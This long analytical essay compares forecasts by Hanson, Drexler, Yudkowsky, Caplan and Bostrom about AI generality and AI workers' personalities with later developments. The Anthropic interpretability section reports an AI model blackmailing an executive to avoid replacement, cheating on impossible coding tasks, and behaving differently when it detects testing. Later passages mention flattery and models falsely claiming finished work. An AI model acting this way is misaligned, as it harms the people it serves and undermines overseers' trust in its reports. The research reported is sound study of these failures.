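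Hanson relied much more on economics. He wrote that almost every new technology appears in many forms and then converges on one that later seems obvious, which is why few people remember steam-powered cars or mail sent through pneumatic tubes. The inventor of an early car did not have to make it fit the local filling stations and repair shops, but once an industry exists, a carmaker who ignores them loses customers. Hanson expected AI developers to converge on standard designs too, under "strong economic pressures to match those standards". Developers who used the standard design could adopt each other's improvements, while those who started from scratch on their own would fall behind. He found it hard to imagine one developer getting far ahead if many were competing for market share in this way.

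But Hanson's conclusion also depended on his belief that a mind's power comes mainly from its content (its huge stock of knowledge, habits and skills) and less from its architecture, or overall design. He compared minds to cities. Someone could build a better-planned New York in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city is valuable for the people already in it and the many things they do. If he was wrong about minds, a developer with a much better architecture could abandon the common standard and still win, however strong the pressure to conform.

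### Drexler's economy of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, called his model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service is a type of task that an AI system performs for someone, such as translating a text or recognising speech. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers would combine separate components for vision, planning and speech. One service would be developing new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general mind could, although no single part would be such a mind.

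Drexler replied to two arguments that developers would inevitably build a general agent. The first was that self-improving AI might become such an agent almost automatically. This is a claim about how intelligence works, and he answered that people could use the same ability to automate ordinary research and development. The second was a market-selection argument, that a general agent would be so valuable that developers could not resist building it. He answered that military and economic competition "do not in themselves call for such agents". Buyers want the service, and they care about its quality, reliability and price.

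That answer shows only that the market gives neither kind of system an advantage. To predict that specialised systems would win, Drexler also had to argue that they would be better or cheaper. He reasoned that an organic chemist needs to know little about financial management, so people can learn the two subjects separately and at the same time. He thought this was also true of machines. The networks that recognised faces in 2019 were different from those that played Go or translated French, and Drexler wrote that "Generality is a challenge, not a default". He expected diminishing returns from any attempt to make one system cover all human knowledge.

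One part of his report is hard to score because its description of CAIS would fit almost any capable AI product. He wrote that the "comprehensive" in CAIS means effectively the same as the "general" in AGI, and that services include coordinating other services behind a single seamless interface. Two narrower versions of his view could turn out false. One is that developers would build broad products from separately trained, task-focused systems. The other is that making a single system more general would bring diminishing returns.

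Hanson reviewed the report in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, where he asked how many tasks one system would have to cover before splitting it up became wasteful. He compared fears of one giant AI to Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would end in a few enormous firms. Economists explain the size of firms partly by the choice to "make or buy". A firm makes something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with a supplier. Otherwise it buys, and smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson expected AI systems to follow the same rule.

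The critics Hanson quoted expected AI to come in large, general units rather than many small, specialised ones. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah drew on the history of machine learning, in which systems trained as a whole, from input to output, had repeatedly beaten systems assembled from designed parts. Shah expected service-like systems to arrive first, because they need less computing power, and a single general system to later outperform them at most tasks. Another critic argued that if many services needed similar faculties, unifying them would probably be more efficient. Hanson replied that even the best machine-learning systems at the time had a lot of internal structure, and that larger ones would need more.

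### Who would have been more surprised?

In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn scored the predictions Hanson and Yudkowsky had made in their debate. 1a3orn imagined one person who had believed Hanson in 2008 and another who had believed Yudkowsky, and asked which of them would have been more surprised by later events. Vague predictions can be scored this way, but the scorer has to decide what each believer would have expected.

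The clearest verdict favoured Yudkowsky and concerned Cyc, a project to build AI by typing in millions of facts and rules by hand. Hanson thought Cyc promising and said he would expect serious AI projects to import its knowledge if content mattered as much as its founder believed. Yudkowsky proposed testing Cyc by replacing every English word in its database with a random string and seeing what the system could still do. He thought it might still be able to count and check some simple logic, but would turn out to know nothing about the real world. Modern language models have not needed Cyc, and they far surpass it. 1a3orn also gave Yudkowsky a little credit for expecting AI to arrive before computer copies of human brains.

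Hanson's view of computing power held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's if someone wrote the right program. Hanson said in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. The following year AlexNet, an image-recognition network, started the boom in deep learning, largely because it ran on graphics chips. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months.

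The predictions about sharing matter most here because they test Hanson's claim about commercial pressure. Yudkowsky had predicted that AI systems would find it very hard to exchange what they had learned, or even improvements to their design. If two AIs each formed a concept of an apple, he wrote, their thoughts would effectively be in different languages. 1a3orn sided with Hanson on both points. Most developers had settled on neural networks, mostly transformers, so an improvement to transformers would help with speech and images as well as text. Developers also routinely took a network that someone else had trained and adapted it to a new task. In some cases they could combine two networks by averaging their weights.

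Several commenters disagreed. One thought Yudkowsky had been more accurate about sharing, because developers mostly train new systems without reusing anything from old ones, which a believer in Hanson's view would have found very surprising. Others pointed out that averaging weights requires two networks to have started from the same point and followed similar early training, which rules out most pairs of large language models. On computing power, one commenter suggested that researchers in 2008 would have made more progress if given today's papers than if given today's hardware. Another thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning could not work at all, since he expected each skill to need a lot of custom engineering.

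Much of the dispute about sharing disappears if we judge designs and trained parts separately. Designs converged, as Hanson predicted, while trained parts spread much less. A developer can adapt an open-weight model, but companies competing at the frontier train their own models rather than buy pieces of each other's. Hanson's reasoning about standards therefore worked for ideas, which rivals can copy from a published paper, but failed for the expensive products of training, which companies have strong reasons to keep to themselves.

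The convergence also didn't come about quite as he described. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and other laboratories adopted it because it trained well on large amounts of data. No supplier or customer required it. This was selection by copying, with ease of training as the criterion.

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, although someone who weighted Cyc heavily could call it a draw. Two harder questions stayed open, one of which was whether AI would need the accumulated content of human civilisation. AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, was evidence for Yudkowsky's side. GPT-4, which learned from a large fraction of everything people have written, was evidence for Hanson's. Hanson was right that the content mattered but wrong about how a machine could acquire it. He had said it was "pure fantasy" to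 expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, and pretraining on raw text comes fairly close to that.

The other open question was how general AI systems would be. Yudkowsky said years later that GPT-3 had vindicated him, because it was simple in design yet worked across many fields. 1a3orn searched the text of the debate and could not find him clearly predicting this. Yudkowsky did say that an AI able to replace a human biology researcher would also have to be able to learn many other jobs, much as an economy that can make toasters can also make light bulbs. In 2023, 1a3orn thought it was too early to judge that claim. The claim looks considerably better now that the same models write software, search the literature and solve mathematical problems.

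### Why foundation models upset the picture

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. The models that followed could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, although nobody had trained a separate system for each task. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, and that language models had "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut one of his arguments against general systems. He still thought his abstract model fitted reality quite well, because companies were adapting general models to particular roles.

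Matthew Barnett, a researcher who still agreed with much of the report, argued in 2023 that it was incomplete. He read it as describing an economy in which developers train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that are cheapest to automate. That may be reasonable when training is cheap, as it mostly was in 2018, but it wastes a great deal of money when each model needs around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

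His example uses invented round numbers. Suppose that automating any one task separately costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a developer can spend $999 billion once on a general model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task. For n tasks, in billions of dollars:

separate systems = 1,000n

one general model, adapted = 999 + n

| Tasks automated | Separate systems | General model, adapted | General model's cost per task |
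|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion | $100.9 billion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion | $11.0 billion |

The two approaches cost the same for a single task, but separate systems cost 91 times as much for a hundred. Firms using separate systems would automate one task after another over many years, as they could afford it, while firms using a general model would go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything. Barnett called this one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted. He added that generality grows gradually from one model to the next, so how sudden the change would be was still debatable.

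The example depends heavily on the assumption that automating a single narrow task costs as much as automating general ability. If a specialised system cost $10 billion, the general model would become cheaper only after 111 tasks. Someone who believed in 2019 that narrow systems were cheap and general ones nearly impossible could accept all of Barnett's arithmetic and still side with Drexler. The disagreement was about costs, which nobody could work out by reasoning about competition. Researchers learned them by training GPT-2 and its successors.

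Barnett also explained why specialised systems would not disappear. A general model is usually larger than any one task requires, so it costs more to run. Suppose a general model costs 1 cent per request and a smaller version, specialised for one task, costs 0.2 cents. If the smaller version costs $80,000 to make, it pays for itself after 10 million requests. Translation may easily reach that volume, but a firm's annual report to its regulator will not. A firm that specialises also risks the general model's price falling before it recovers the $80,000. If competition halves that price, the smaller version needs nearly 27 million requests to pay for itself.

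### Have systems with many parts become dominant?

Drexler went further in a summary of two years of his essays. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* states that "Compound, multi-component AI systems have become dominant" and that his framework anticipated this. As support, it cites a sentence that Berkeley AI Research published in February 2024, which said such systems were increasingly producing the best results. That is a weaker claim than dominance, and it was made before most of the products it would have to describe existed. Whether Drexler is right depends a good deal on what counts as a component.

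Some specialised parts are inside the model. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a gate sends each token to a few of them. Drexler pointed to a 2017 translation system of this kind, whose experts came to specialise in particular features of grammar and meaning although nobody had assigned them these specialities. The design has since become common in very large models. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion (under 6%) for each token.

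The mixture-of-experts design supports Drexler's view that dividing labour is efficient. It is poor evidence for an economy of services, though, because the developer trains all the experts together and sells them as a single general system, and customers can't buy one expert separately or swap it for a rival's.

Routers are closer to what Drexler described. A router sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the version in ChatGPT combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router to choose between them. This fits Drexler's 2023 expectation that the best general language systems would use several models. But OpenAI said at the time that it planned to merge these abilities into one model, and in December 2025 it stopped switching free users to the reasoning model automatically.

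This approach did better in *ToolOrchestra* (2025), in which Su, Diao and colleagues from Nvidia and its academic partners trained a small model (8 billion parameters) to decide which tools and other models to call at each step. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, it scored 37.1%, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was about 2.5 times as efficient. However, GPT-5 was one of the models it could call, so the result shows the value of adding a specialised coordinator to general models, but doesn't show that specialists can replace them.

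Evidence on teams of agents is more mixed. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a team in which Claude Opus 4 led several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's own test of research tasks. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. Some of the improvement probably came from the extra tokens rather than from the division of labour.

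In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues dealt with that problem by giving single agents and teams the same tools and comparable token budgets. They compared 180 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into independent pieces, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Passing work between agents used tokens that a single agent could spend on the problem.

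This is roughly what the "make or buy" rule would predict. Splitting the work helps when the pieces need little coordination and does more harm than good when they need a lot. It also means that neither teams nor single agents are better for all tasks.

The operating system that Google's agents built cannot settle the question either. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues describe it as a showcase for a new general model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a new agent app, Antigravity 2.0. Such a demonstration does not show how far one agent would have got with the same budget.

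The agents in such teams also differ from the specialists Drexler had in mind in 2019. In Anthropic's team, the subagents were copies of one general model with different instructions. A company can turn the same model into a researcher, a critic or a tester by changing a paragraph of instructions, which costs almost nothing compared with training a specialist. Drexler similarly wrote in 2023 that generality makes it easier to specialise.

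When developers have built specialists for hard reasoning, general models have tended to catch up. OpenAI entered a model called o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI had trained the model further on programming and given it a hand-designed procedure for generating, sorting and submitting solutions. The model finished around the middle of the field. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI reported that its later general model, o3, passed the gold-medal threshold on the same problems without such a procedure. Shah had described this pattern in 2019, with the structured system coming first and the general one overtaking it.

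On narrower tasks, small specialists have done better. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Land*, adapted ten small open-weight models to 31 tasks, and the adapted models beat GPT-4 by 10 points on average. GPT-4 was the leading general model when it came out in 2023, but general models have improved a great deal since, so the size of that gap is out of date. The small models also started out as general models. A company that makes specialists this way has the costs in the second column of Barnett's example, because it pays a little to adapt a model that already has broad abilities.

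### Verdict

Trained models, products and the industry changed in different directions. Trained models became more general. Drexler's report was wrong about this, and so was Hanson insofar as he expected each skill to need its own engineering. The critics who expected unified systems to win on efficiency were right. Yudkowsky was right that an AI able to do one difficult job would be able to learn many others. His larger prediction, of one AI that outgrows the world within weeks, had not come true by December 2026, but he gave no date for it, so it remains open.

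Products moved towards Drexler's picture. The leading ones combine models with search, software tools, other models and sometimes teams of agents. Drexler correctly predicted that customers would buy services and that companies would assemble them from parts. But "dominant" is too strong as a claim about performance, because extra parts improve results on some tasks and worsen them on others. In most of these products, a general model also handles the difficult reasoning, and the other parts would be of little use without it.

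The industry partly fits both pictures. Many firms sell AI products, as Hanson and Drexler expected, but most of them depend on foundation models from a few companies. Barnett made a stronger claim, that little of the market would be left for anyone who fell behind. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to Drexler's work, lists the trend towards very large models that only a few players can build among the important questions he says little about. Hanson's prediction that designs would converge came true across the industry. It was also more accurate than simply extrapolating the 2008 trend, which would have suggested that every project would keep using its own design.

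None of the original forecasts gave a date, so we can't credit them for timing, though Shah came closest by predicting the order of events. Almost all AI systems were narrow in 2019, so anyone who assumed this would continue would have made Drexler's mistake about trained models, even without a theory of services.

Competition probably explains why products combine several models better than it explains why the models themselves are general. Firms that pay for every token have a strong reason to send easy questions to cheaper models, and their rivals can copy them. But even a laboratory without competitors would have saved just as much by training one model and adapting it a hundred times. General models won because developers discovered that training on broad data produced abilities that carried over from one task to another. Once developers knew this, competition pushed them all towards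 general models, but before 2019 the same pressure could have led to either general or specialised ones.

Specialised systems have lasted longest where a general language model has the wrong kind of input or output, or where a simple task comes up so often that running costs matter most. Drexler said in 2023 that protein design, image generation and robot control would keep using a variety of networks and training methods. But many general models can now read and produce images, which once required specialised systems.

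## Emotionless or humanlike AI workers

A general-purpose AI model could be impersonal, or it could have moods, tastes and loyalties much like a person's. In 2016 the economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan debated which kind competition would produce. Both assumed that employers would choose the most productive workers available. Caplan expected these workers to be docile and "robot-like", while Hanson expected them to be recognisably human.

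They were arguing about brain emulations, or ems, which are hypothetical computer copies of particular human brains. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes scanning a brain and running a model with the same connections on a fast computer. An employer could then train one em to do a job and copy it a million times. Hanson expected cheap ems within perhaps a century, and thought they would displace humans in most jobs.

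Copying would make selection among workers far stronger than it is today. A hospital cannot staff every ward with its best nurse, but an employer of ems could come close to this by copying its best worker. A slight advantage in productivity could therefore determine what nearly every worker in an industry is like.

### Caplan's case for docility

In his book, Hanson often infers what ems would do from what people do, but he also assumes that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan thought these conflicted and asked why employers wouldn't pick "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who served without complaint. If they did, most of what Hanson had inferred from ordinary people would be wrong.

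In July 2016 Caplan laid out his reasoning in five steps.

1. Most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them.
2. Humans would at first control which brains to copy and how the copies lived. Without moral or legal barriers they would follow their own interests, and slavery would be one of their options.
3. The only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that owners don't know exactly what each worker can do, especially if the owners can select docile people in advance.
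4. Owners of ems would know. They could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, and then demand the same performance from every other copy on threat of pain.
5. Humans would stay in control, because treating ems well would cost more as their numbers grew, and because ems, bred for docility like farm animals, would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

He concluded that a large majority of ems would in effect be slaves with little human personality.

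The third step depends on a problem slaveholders faced. An owner who sets a quota too high punishes people who could never have met it. In his reply to Hanson, also titled *The Age of Em*, Caplan gives the extreme case of an owner who executes everyone below the 90th percentile of output and so has to kill 90% of the slaves. He thought this was why slaveholders often offered rewards as well as threats. An owner of ems would know from the test copies that the others could meet the quota.

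A reader, Peter McCluskey, doubted that owners would know so much. Ems would think far faster than people, so an owner who checked once a day would leave an ordinary em alone for three or four years of its own time, about as long as the longest sea voyages of past centuries. Owners could appoint fast ems to supervise the others, but those supervisors would need judgement and freedom. Hanson, in *Caplan Debate Status*, also objected to the starting point. The first scans would destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned would expect decent treatment as ems, or someone would have to kill them against their will.

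Threats alone might produce frightened workers rather than docile ones. Caplan (2016) explained that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend anything on scaring them, which is why slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers". Copying a docile person would be a quicker way to get docile workers.

### Hanson's case for recognisable people

Hanson argued in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that if employers want the most productive workers, the best evidence about ems is the most productive people, living or historical. The ones he knew were "not remotely" robot-like. He accepted that ems might be somewhat more submissive than workers today and work longer hours. But men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today.

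Hanson also relied on research into what motivates workers. He writes in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work, and that employers who want creativity, careful thought, initiative or persuasion mostly use other incentives. He drew on dozens of articles about productivity for the book, and none suggested that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs.

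Caplan replied that this research studies people who can quit. Free workers leave employers who hurt them, so the absence of pain from modern offices doesn't show that pain would fail with workers who can't leave. He gave the example of the Soviet nuclear programme, whose leading scientists built a bomb quickly while fearing execution if they failed.

This is the main point of dispute about motivation, and neither economist had good evidence on it. Caplan was right that research on free workers may not apply to captive ones. But his one example, the Soviet atomic bomb, doesn't separate the effect of fear from other causes, since the Soviet state also rewarded its leading physicists generously and had stolen American designs. American scientists, who were free to resign, had built a bomb four years earlier. Caplan accepted that Soviet and Nazi labour camps were unproductive, but argued that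 this was because their main purpose was to crush enemies.

Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* reviewed the economics of slavery for evidence about captive workers. Owners tended to control slaves' every action and threaten them with pain when the work was simple, such as rowing a galley, mining silver or picking cotton. Domestic slaves and those with complex jobs more often had some discretion, rarely suffered deliberate pain, and could earn a little money, sometimes enough to buy their freedom. Hanson expected most em jobs to be complex, and harsh control to be inefficient for most of them as a result.

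His review was hasty in places. He wrote that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the American South, but the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, pointed out that the share ranged from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. The correction weakens Hanson's suggestion that slavery is usually uncommon even where it is legal, but it doesn't affect the link between simple work and harsh control.

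For docility itself, Hanson looked at personality research. Psychologists count docility as part of passivity, which correlates with neuroticism and, less strongly, with agreeableness and low openness. In most jobs, agreeable people tend to be more productive and neurotic people less productive. Hanson found no data on what slave buyers paid for docility, but he did find that they paid more for a guarantee that a slave would not run away, which gives Caplan some support.

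Hanson added in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility could be a huge priority only if rebellions were frequent and costly. Either the rebellions or the extreme docility needed to prevent them would then make slaves less profitable than free workers.

Both economists could be right about different jobs. Suppose an independent em produces $100 of work a day and costs $15 to supervise, while a docile em costs $3 to supervise. The employer does better with the docile em only if it produces more than $88 of work a day. That is likely in data entry but much less likely in research, where a worker who never questions instructions may miss the most valuable ideas.

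Caplan's comparison with farm animals has the same limit. Breeders could make cattle docile without losing much, because a cow needs no initiative to give milk, but shepherds bred dogs bold enough to confront a flock. When Caplan (2016) posted his slides from a debate with Hanson, one reader objected that breeders cannot redesign an animal's brain the way engineers can redesign a computer. Engineers might therefore be able to separate traits that occur together in people, such as docility and neuroticism, which would help Caplan's case.

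Robin Hanson's *Alexander on Age of Em* quotes the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who predicted that engineers would alter and drug ems (emulated human brains) until they could think only about work and were "effectively inhuman". Hanson replied that seemingly wasteful human habits often make people productive. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind may notice a hidden problem, and people who attend only to their tasks lose out to those who build relationships. These are facts about existing human brains, and nobody knows how many would still hold after extensive redesign.

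### Caplan's audit of five pages

Caplan told Hanson that if ems were robot-like slaves, at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong. Hanson thought most of the book didn't depend on how docile ems were, and challenged him to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan used a random number generator to choose the pages from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, commented on 23 passages, and lowered his estimate to 80%.

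Hanson's own count excluded two passages on which Caplan had given no clear verdict and two that he thought Caplan had misread, leaving 19. Caplan disagreed with 12 of these, or 63%. Six of the disagreements came from his belief that ems would be robot-like, and two more came from his belief that they would own nothing. Hanson put the figure at 31% without the six robot-related disagreements, but this counts those six passages as correct. Leaving them out altogether gives six disagreements out of 13 passages, or 46%.

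Eight of the 12 disagreements depended on whether ems would be docile or enslaved, which supports Caplan's claim that this question mattered a great deal to the book. The audit could not show who was right on that question.

### Bostrom's economy without minds

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) considers an outcome worse than docile workers. He imagines that engineers learn to separate the parts of emulated minds and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more. An emulated mind might begin by buying arithmetic from a specialist supplier, then buy help with language, and eventually pay for a module that makes its personal decisions. More efficient rivals would outcompete minds that preferred to think for themselves. The economy could end up full of intelligent structures with nobody conscious to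 benefit from them.

In a second scenario, the workers are still conscious but do only drab, repetitive work. Humour, love, games and art helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help anyone compete in an economy of ems. People use them partly to show off their health or talent. Bostrom thought future workers might prove their abilities using fewer resources by having an auditor inspect them, much as lenders now trust bank statements more than expensive watches.

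Bostrom wrote that he was not claiming this would happen. He wanted to undermine confidence that evolution tends towards good outcomes, and he allowed that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind. His paper should be read as a warning about what could happen. He also thought policy could change which traits succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep the traits people value. But a country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he thought such a policy would require a single authority, such as a world government or a stable alliance of leading powers.

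Language models that use a calculator program for arithmetic resemble part of the first scenario, but no em has given up its mental functions one by one.

Nobody can check the part about consciousness. That would require a way to tell conscious systems from unconscious ones, two designs that differed in consciousness but had similar abilities, and evidence that one was earning more and spreading. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness. A language model's statements about its feelings don't settle the matter, because a model trained on billions of human accounts of feeling could produce similar text whether or not it felt anything. The same problem applies to play. Chatbots write jokes and poems because users ask for them, but Bostrom was concerned with whether anyone would still enjoy such things for their own sake.

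### Language models arrived first

The 2016 dispute depended on the possibility of emulating a human brain, which nobody had done by December 2026. Hanson said in Scientific American's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality* that ems would need cheap computers, detailed enough brain scans, and models of how every kind of brain cell processes signals. In 2024, researchers completed the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which covers about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion.

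Language models offer a test by analogy because, like ems, they get much of their ability from people, are easy to copy and cannot resign, and developers can test thousands of copies before choosing one. The analogy fits Caplan's argument better than Hanson's. Caplan expected little practical difference between ems and other kinds of AI, because employers would choose robot-like people to emulate. Hanson's argument relied on an em being a whole human mind, whose useful and inconvenient traits come together, but a developer can change a language model's manner without finding a different person to copy.

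The models turned out to be both humanlike and compliant. They joke, sympathise and apologise, and they follow most instructions without asking for pay or time off. They refuse some requests, mostly because developers trained them to.

Neither trait required employers to compare workers and pick the best. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) attributes the humanlike manner to how models learn. A model that predicts human text does better if it can represent emotions, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Post-training then teaches it to play a helpful assistant. Developers cannot specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people.

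### What Anthropic found inside Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, looked for such emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character who felt that emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity on the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average for all of them. They called the resulting pattern for each emotion an emotion vector. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

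The vectors responded to meaning as well as particular words. When a user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great, the "terrified" vector was more active for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, although the rest of the message was identical.

The researchers next strengthened or weakened single vectors while the model worked. In one test, the model played a company's email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. With no vector changed, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of attempts. In another test, the researchers gave the model seven programming tasks that it could not pass honestly and counted how often it cheated.

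| Change to the model | Blackmail | Cheating on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger "desperate" vector | 72% | about 70% |
| Weaker "desperate" vector | 0% | about 5% |
| Stronger "calm" vector | 0% | about 10% |
| Weaker "calm" vector | 66% | about 65% |

The changes in the cheating test were twice as strong as those in the blackmail test, and the blackmail results come from an earlier version of the model because the final version was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone. Even so, changing one pattern had a large effect on the model's behavior, so the emotion concepts affect more than tone. A more "desperate" model could also cheat without writing anything that looked desperate.

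This matters for Caplan's idea of driving ems with threats. If something like desperation makes a worker fake results, an owner who relies on fear needs to check the work carefully. But the experiment used impossible tasks, so it doesn't show whether the same pressure would make a model work better or worse on tasks it could finish.

Post-training changed the emotional pattern without replacing it. After post-training, vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" were more active just before the assistant replied, while "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" were less active. When a user asked how the model felt about Anthropic possibly withdrawing it, the "docile" vector was highly active both before and after post-training. In that example at least, the model had already learned from its pretraining data to portray an AI assistant as docile.

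As the researchers stress, none of this shows that Claude feels anything. The same vectors activate for the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters, and they mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers found no sign of a lasting mood in the model's activity, although their methods could have missed one.

### Do customers want warmth?

Training explains how the humanlike manner arose, but competition could still have removed it if customers preferred something more businesslike. OpenAI unintentionally tested this preference on August 7, 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

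OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It said this feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

That figure measures demand for one old model after its successors had become warmer, and free users couldn't choose that model, so it doesn't show that hardly anyone cared about warmth. If one user in twenty had access and the 0.1% is a share of all users, about 2% of those with access were choosing it each day. They were still a small minority, but their complaints were enough to make OpenAI change its newer models. OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, so it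 also had reason not to make the newer models as agreeable as possible.

The controls also weaken the idea that one personality must prevail in the market. An employer of ems who wanted a different temperament would have to copy a different person or alter the em, but OpenAI can use the same model to sell a friendly assistant to one customer and a terse one to another. Competition is therefore less likely to eliminate either personality.

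Companion apps are clearer evidence of demand, because a humanlike character is the product. Replika offers an artificial friend or partner, and Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. In a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. Adults use general chatbots for companionship much less. OpenAI and academic economists studied ChatGPT conversations the same year and classed about 2% of messages as about relationships or personal reflection and 0.4% as games or role play.

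These users are buying companionship, however, while Hanson and Caplan disagreed about workers. The apps show that a humanlike manner can earn money when it is part of the service. The same is probably true of jobs such as tutoring or sales, but the apps don't show that warmth helps a system write better software.

### Laws on humanlike chatbots

Governments have begun to restrict humanlike chatbots even where customers want them. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika to stop using Italians' data, partly because of risks to children. Soon afterwards Replika's owner, Luka, removed erotic conversation from the app. Users protested that their companions had changed personality, and in March Luka restored it for existing customers.

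Later laws deal with companion chatbots directly. Since November 2025, New York has required them to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. A California law in force since January 2026 requires a similar notice where people might otherwise be misled, a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and, for users known to be minors, a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for humanlike AI services, including a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Lawsuits have had an effect too. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, after parents of teenagers who had died or harmed themselves sued the company.

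The American laws allow a chatbot to be warm as long as users know what it is. California's law also exempts chatbots that a business uses only for customer service or internal work. The laws therefore put more pressure on artificial companions than on artificial workers.

### Verdict

Ems don't exist, so neither prediction has been tested directly. By analogy with current AI workers, each economist was right about one trait. Hanson better predicted their manner, since they are far more recognisably human than the workers with hardly any personality that Caplan described. Caplan was closer on obedience, but that was easier to predict because voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa already did what they were told in 2016. Anyone extending that trend would have expected obedient machines with a few scripted jokes.

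Neither economist said when AI workers would have the predicted personalities. Hanson estimated that ems would take perhaps a century to arrive, and much of that time remains. Anyone who expected ems to be the first very capable AI was wrong, because other kinds came first.

Competition had little to do with how models became humanlike. A laboratory without rivals would also have trained on human text, because no other data taught so many skills, and it would have wanted an assistant that followed instructions. Hanson therefore correctly predicted a humanlike manner, but his reason did not apply, since developers did not select humanlike systems for their productivity. Competition had more influence on how warm the models were. OpenAI restored GPT-4o and adjusted its successors because paying customers complained and could have switched to a competitor.

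A humanlike manner is most common in systems that people talk to directly. When a model sorts invoices or passes results to another program, there is no user to appreciate its warmth, and a customer who pays by the token has a reason to want less of it. Output in such work could become as terse as it did in the simulated market that charged for tokens, but a terse model can still rely on the emotion concepts it learned from people.

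## Honest or flattering: would customers reward safe AI?

OpenAI made its newer models warmer because customers complained, and warmth by itself does little harm. But an AI system that has learned to please people may also praise a bad plan, or claim to have finished a job when it hasn't. People who reason from competition disagree about whether the market will correct such faults. Some expect customers to refuse unsafe or dishonest AI, so that firms compete to make it safer and more honest. Others expect any firm that spends time on safety to lose to a rival that doesn't.

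### Why customers might refuse unsafe AI

The psychologist Steven Pinker briefly made the optimistic prediction in June 2020, on a Future of Life Institute podcast with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They were discussing whether an intelligent machine would try to preserve itself. Pinker said someone could program a phone to whine and refuse orders as its battery ran down, but added, "We wouldn't buy one." He also expected engineers to test any system thoroughly before giving it control over anything.

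Russell replied that tests miss faults. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed an error in its arithmetic circuits. Russell agreed that the public can punish an unsafe technology, and gave the example of nuclear power, which he thought had shrunk by a factor of ten or more because of Chernobyl. But the public turned against careful reactor builders as well as careless ones. If AI customers react the same way, a firm gains little by being safer than its rivals.

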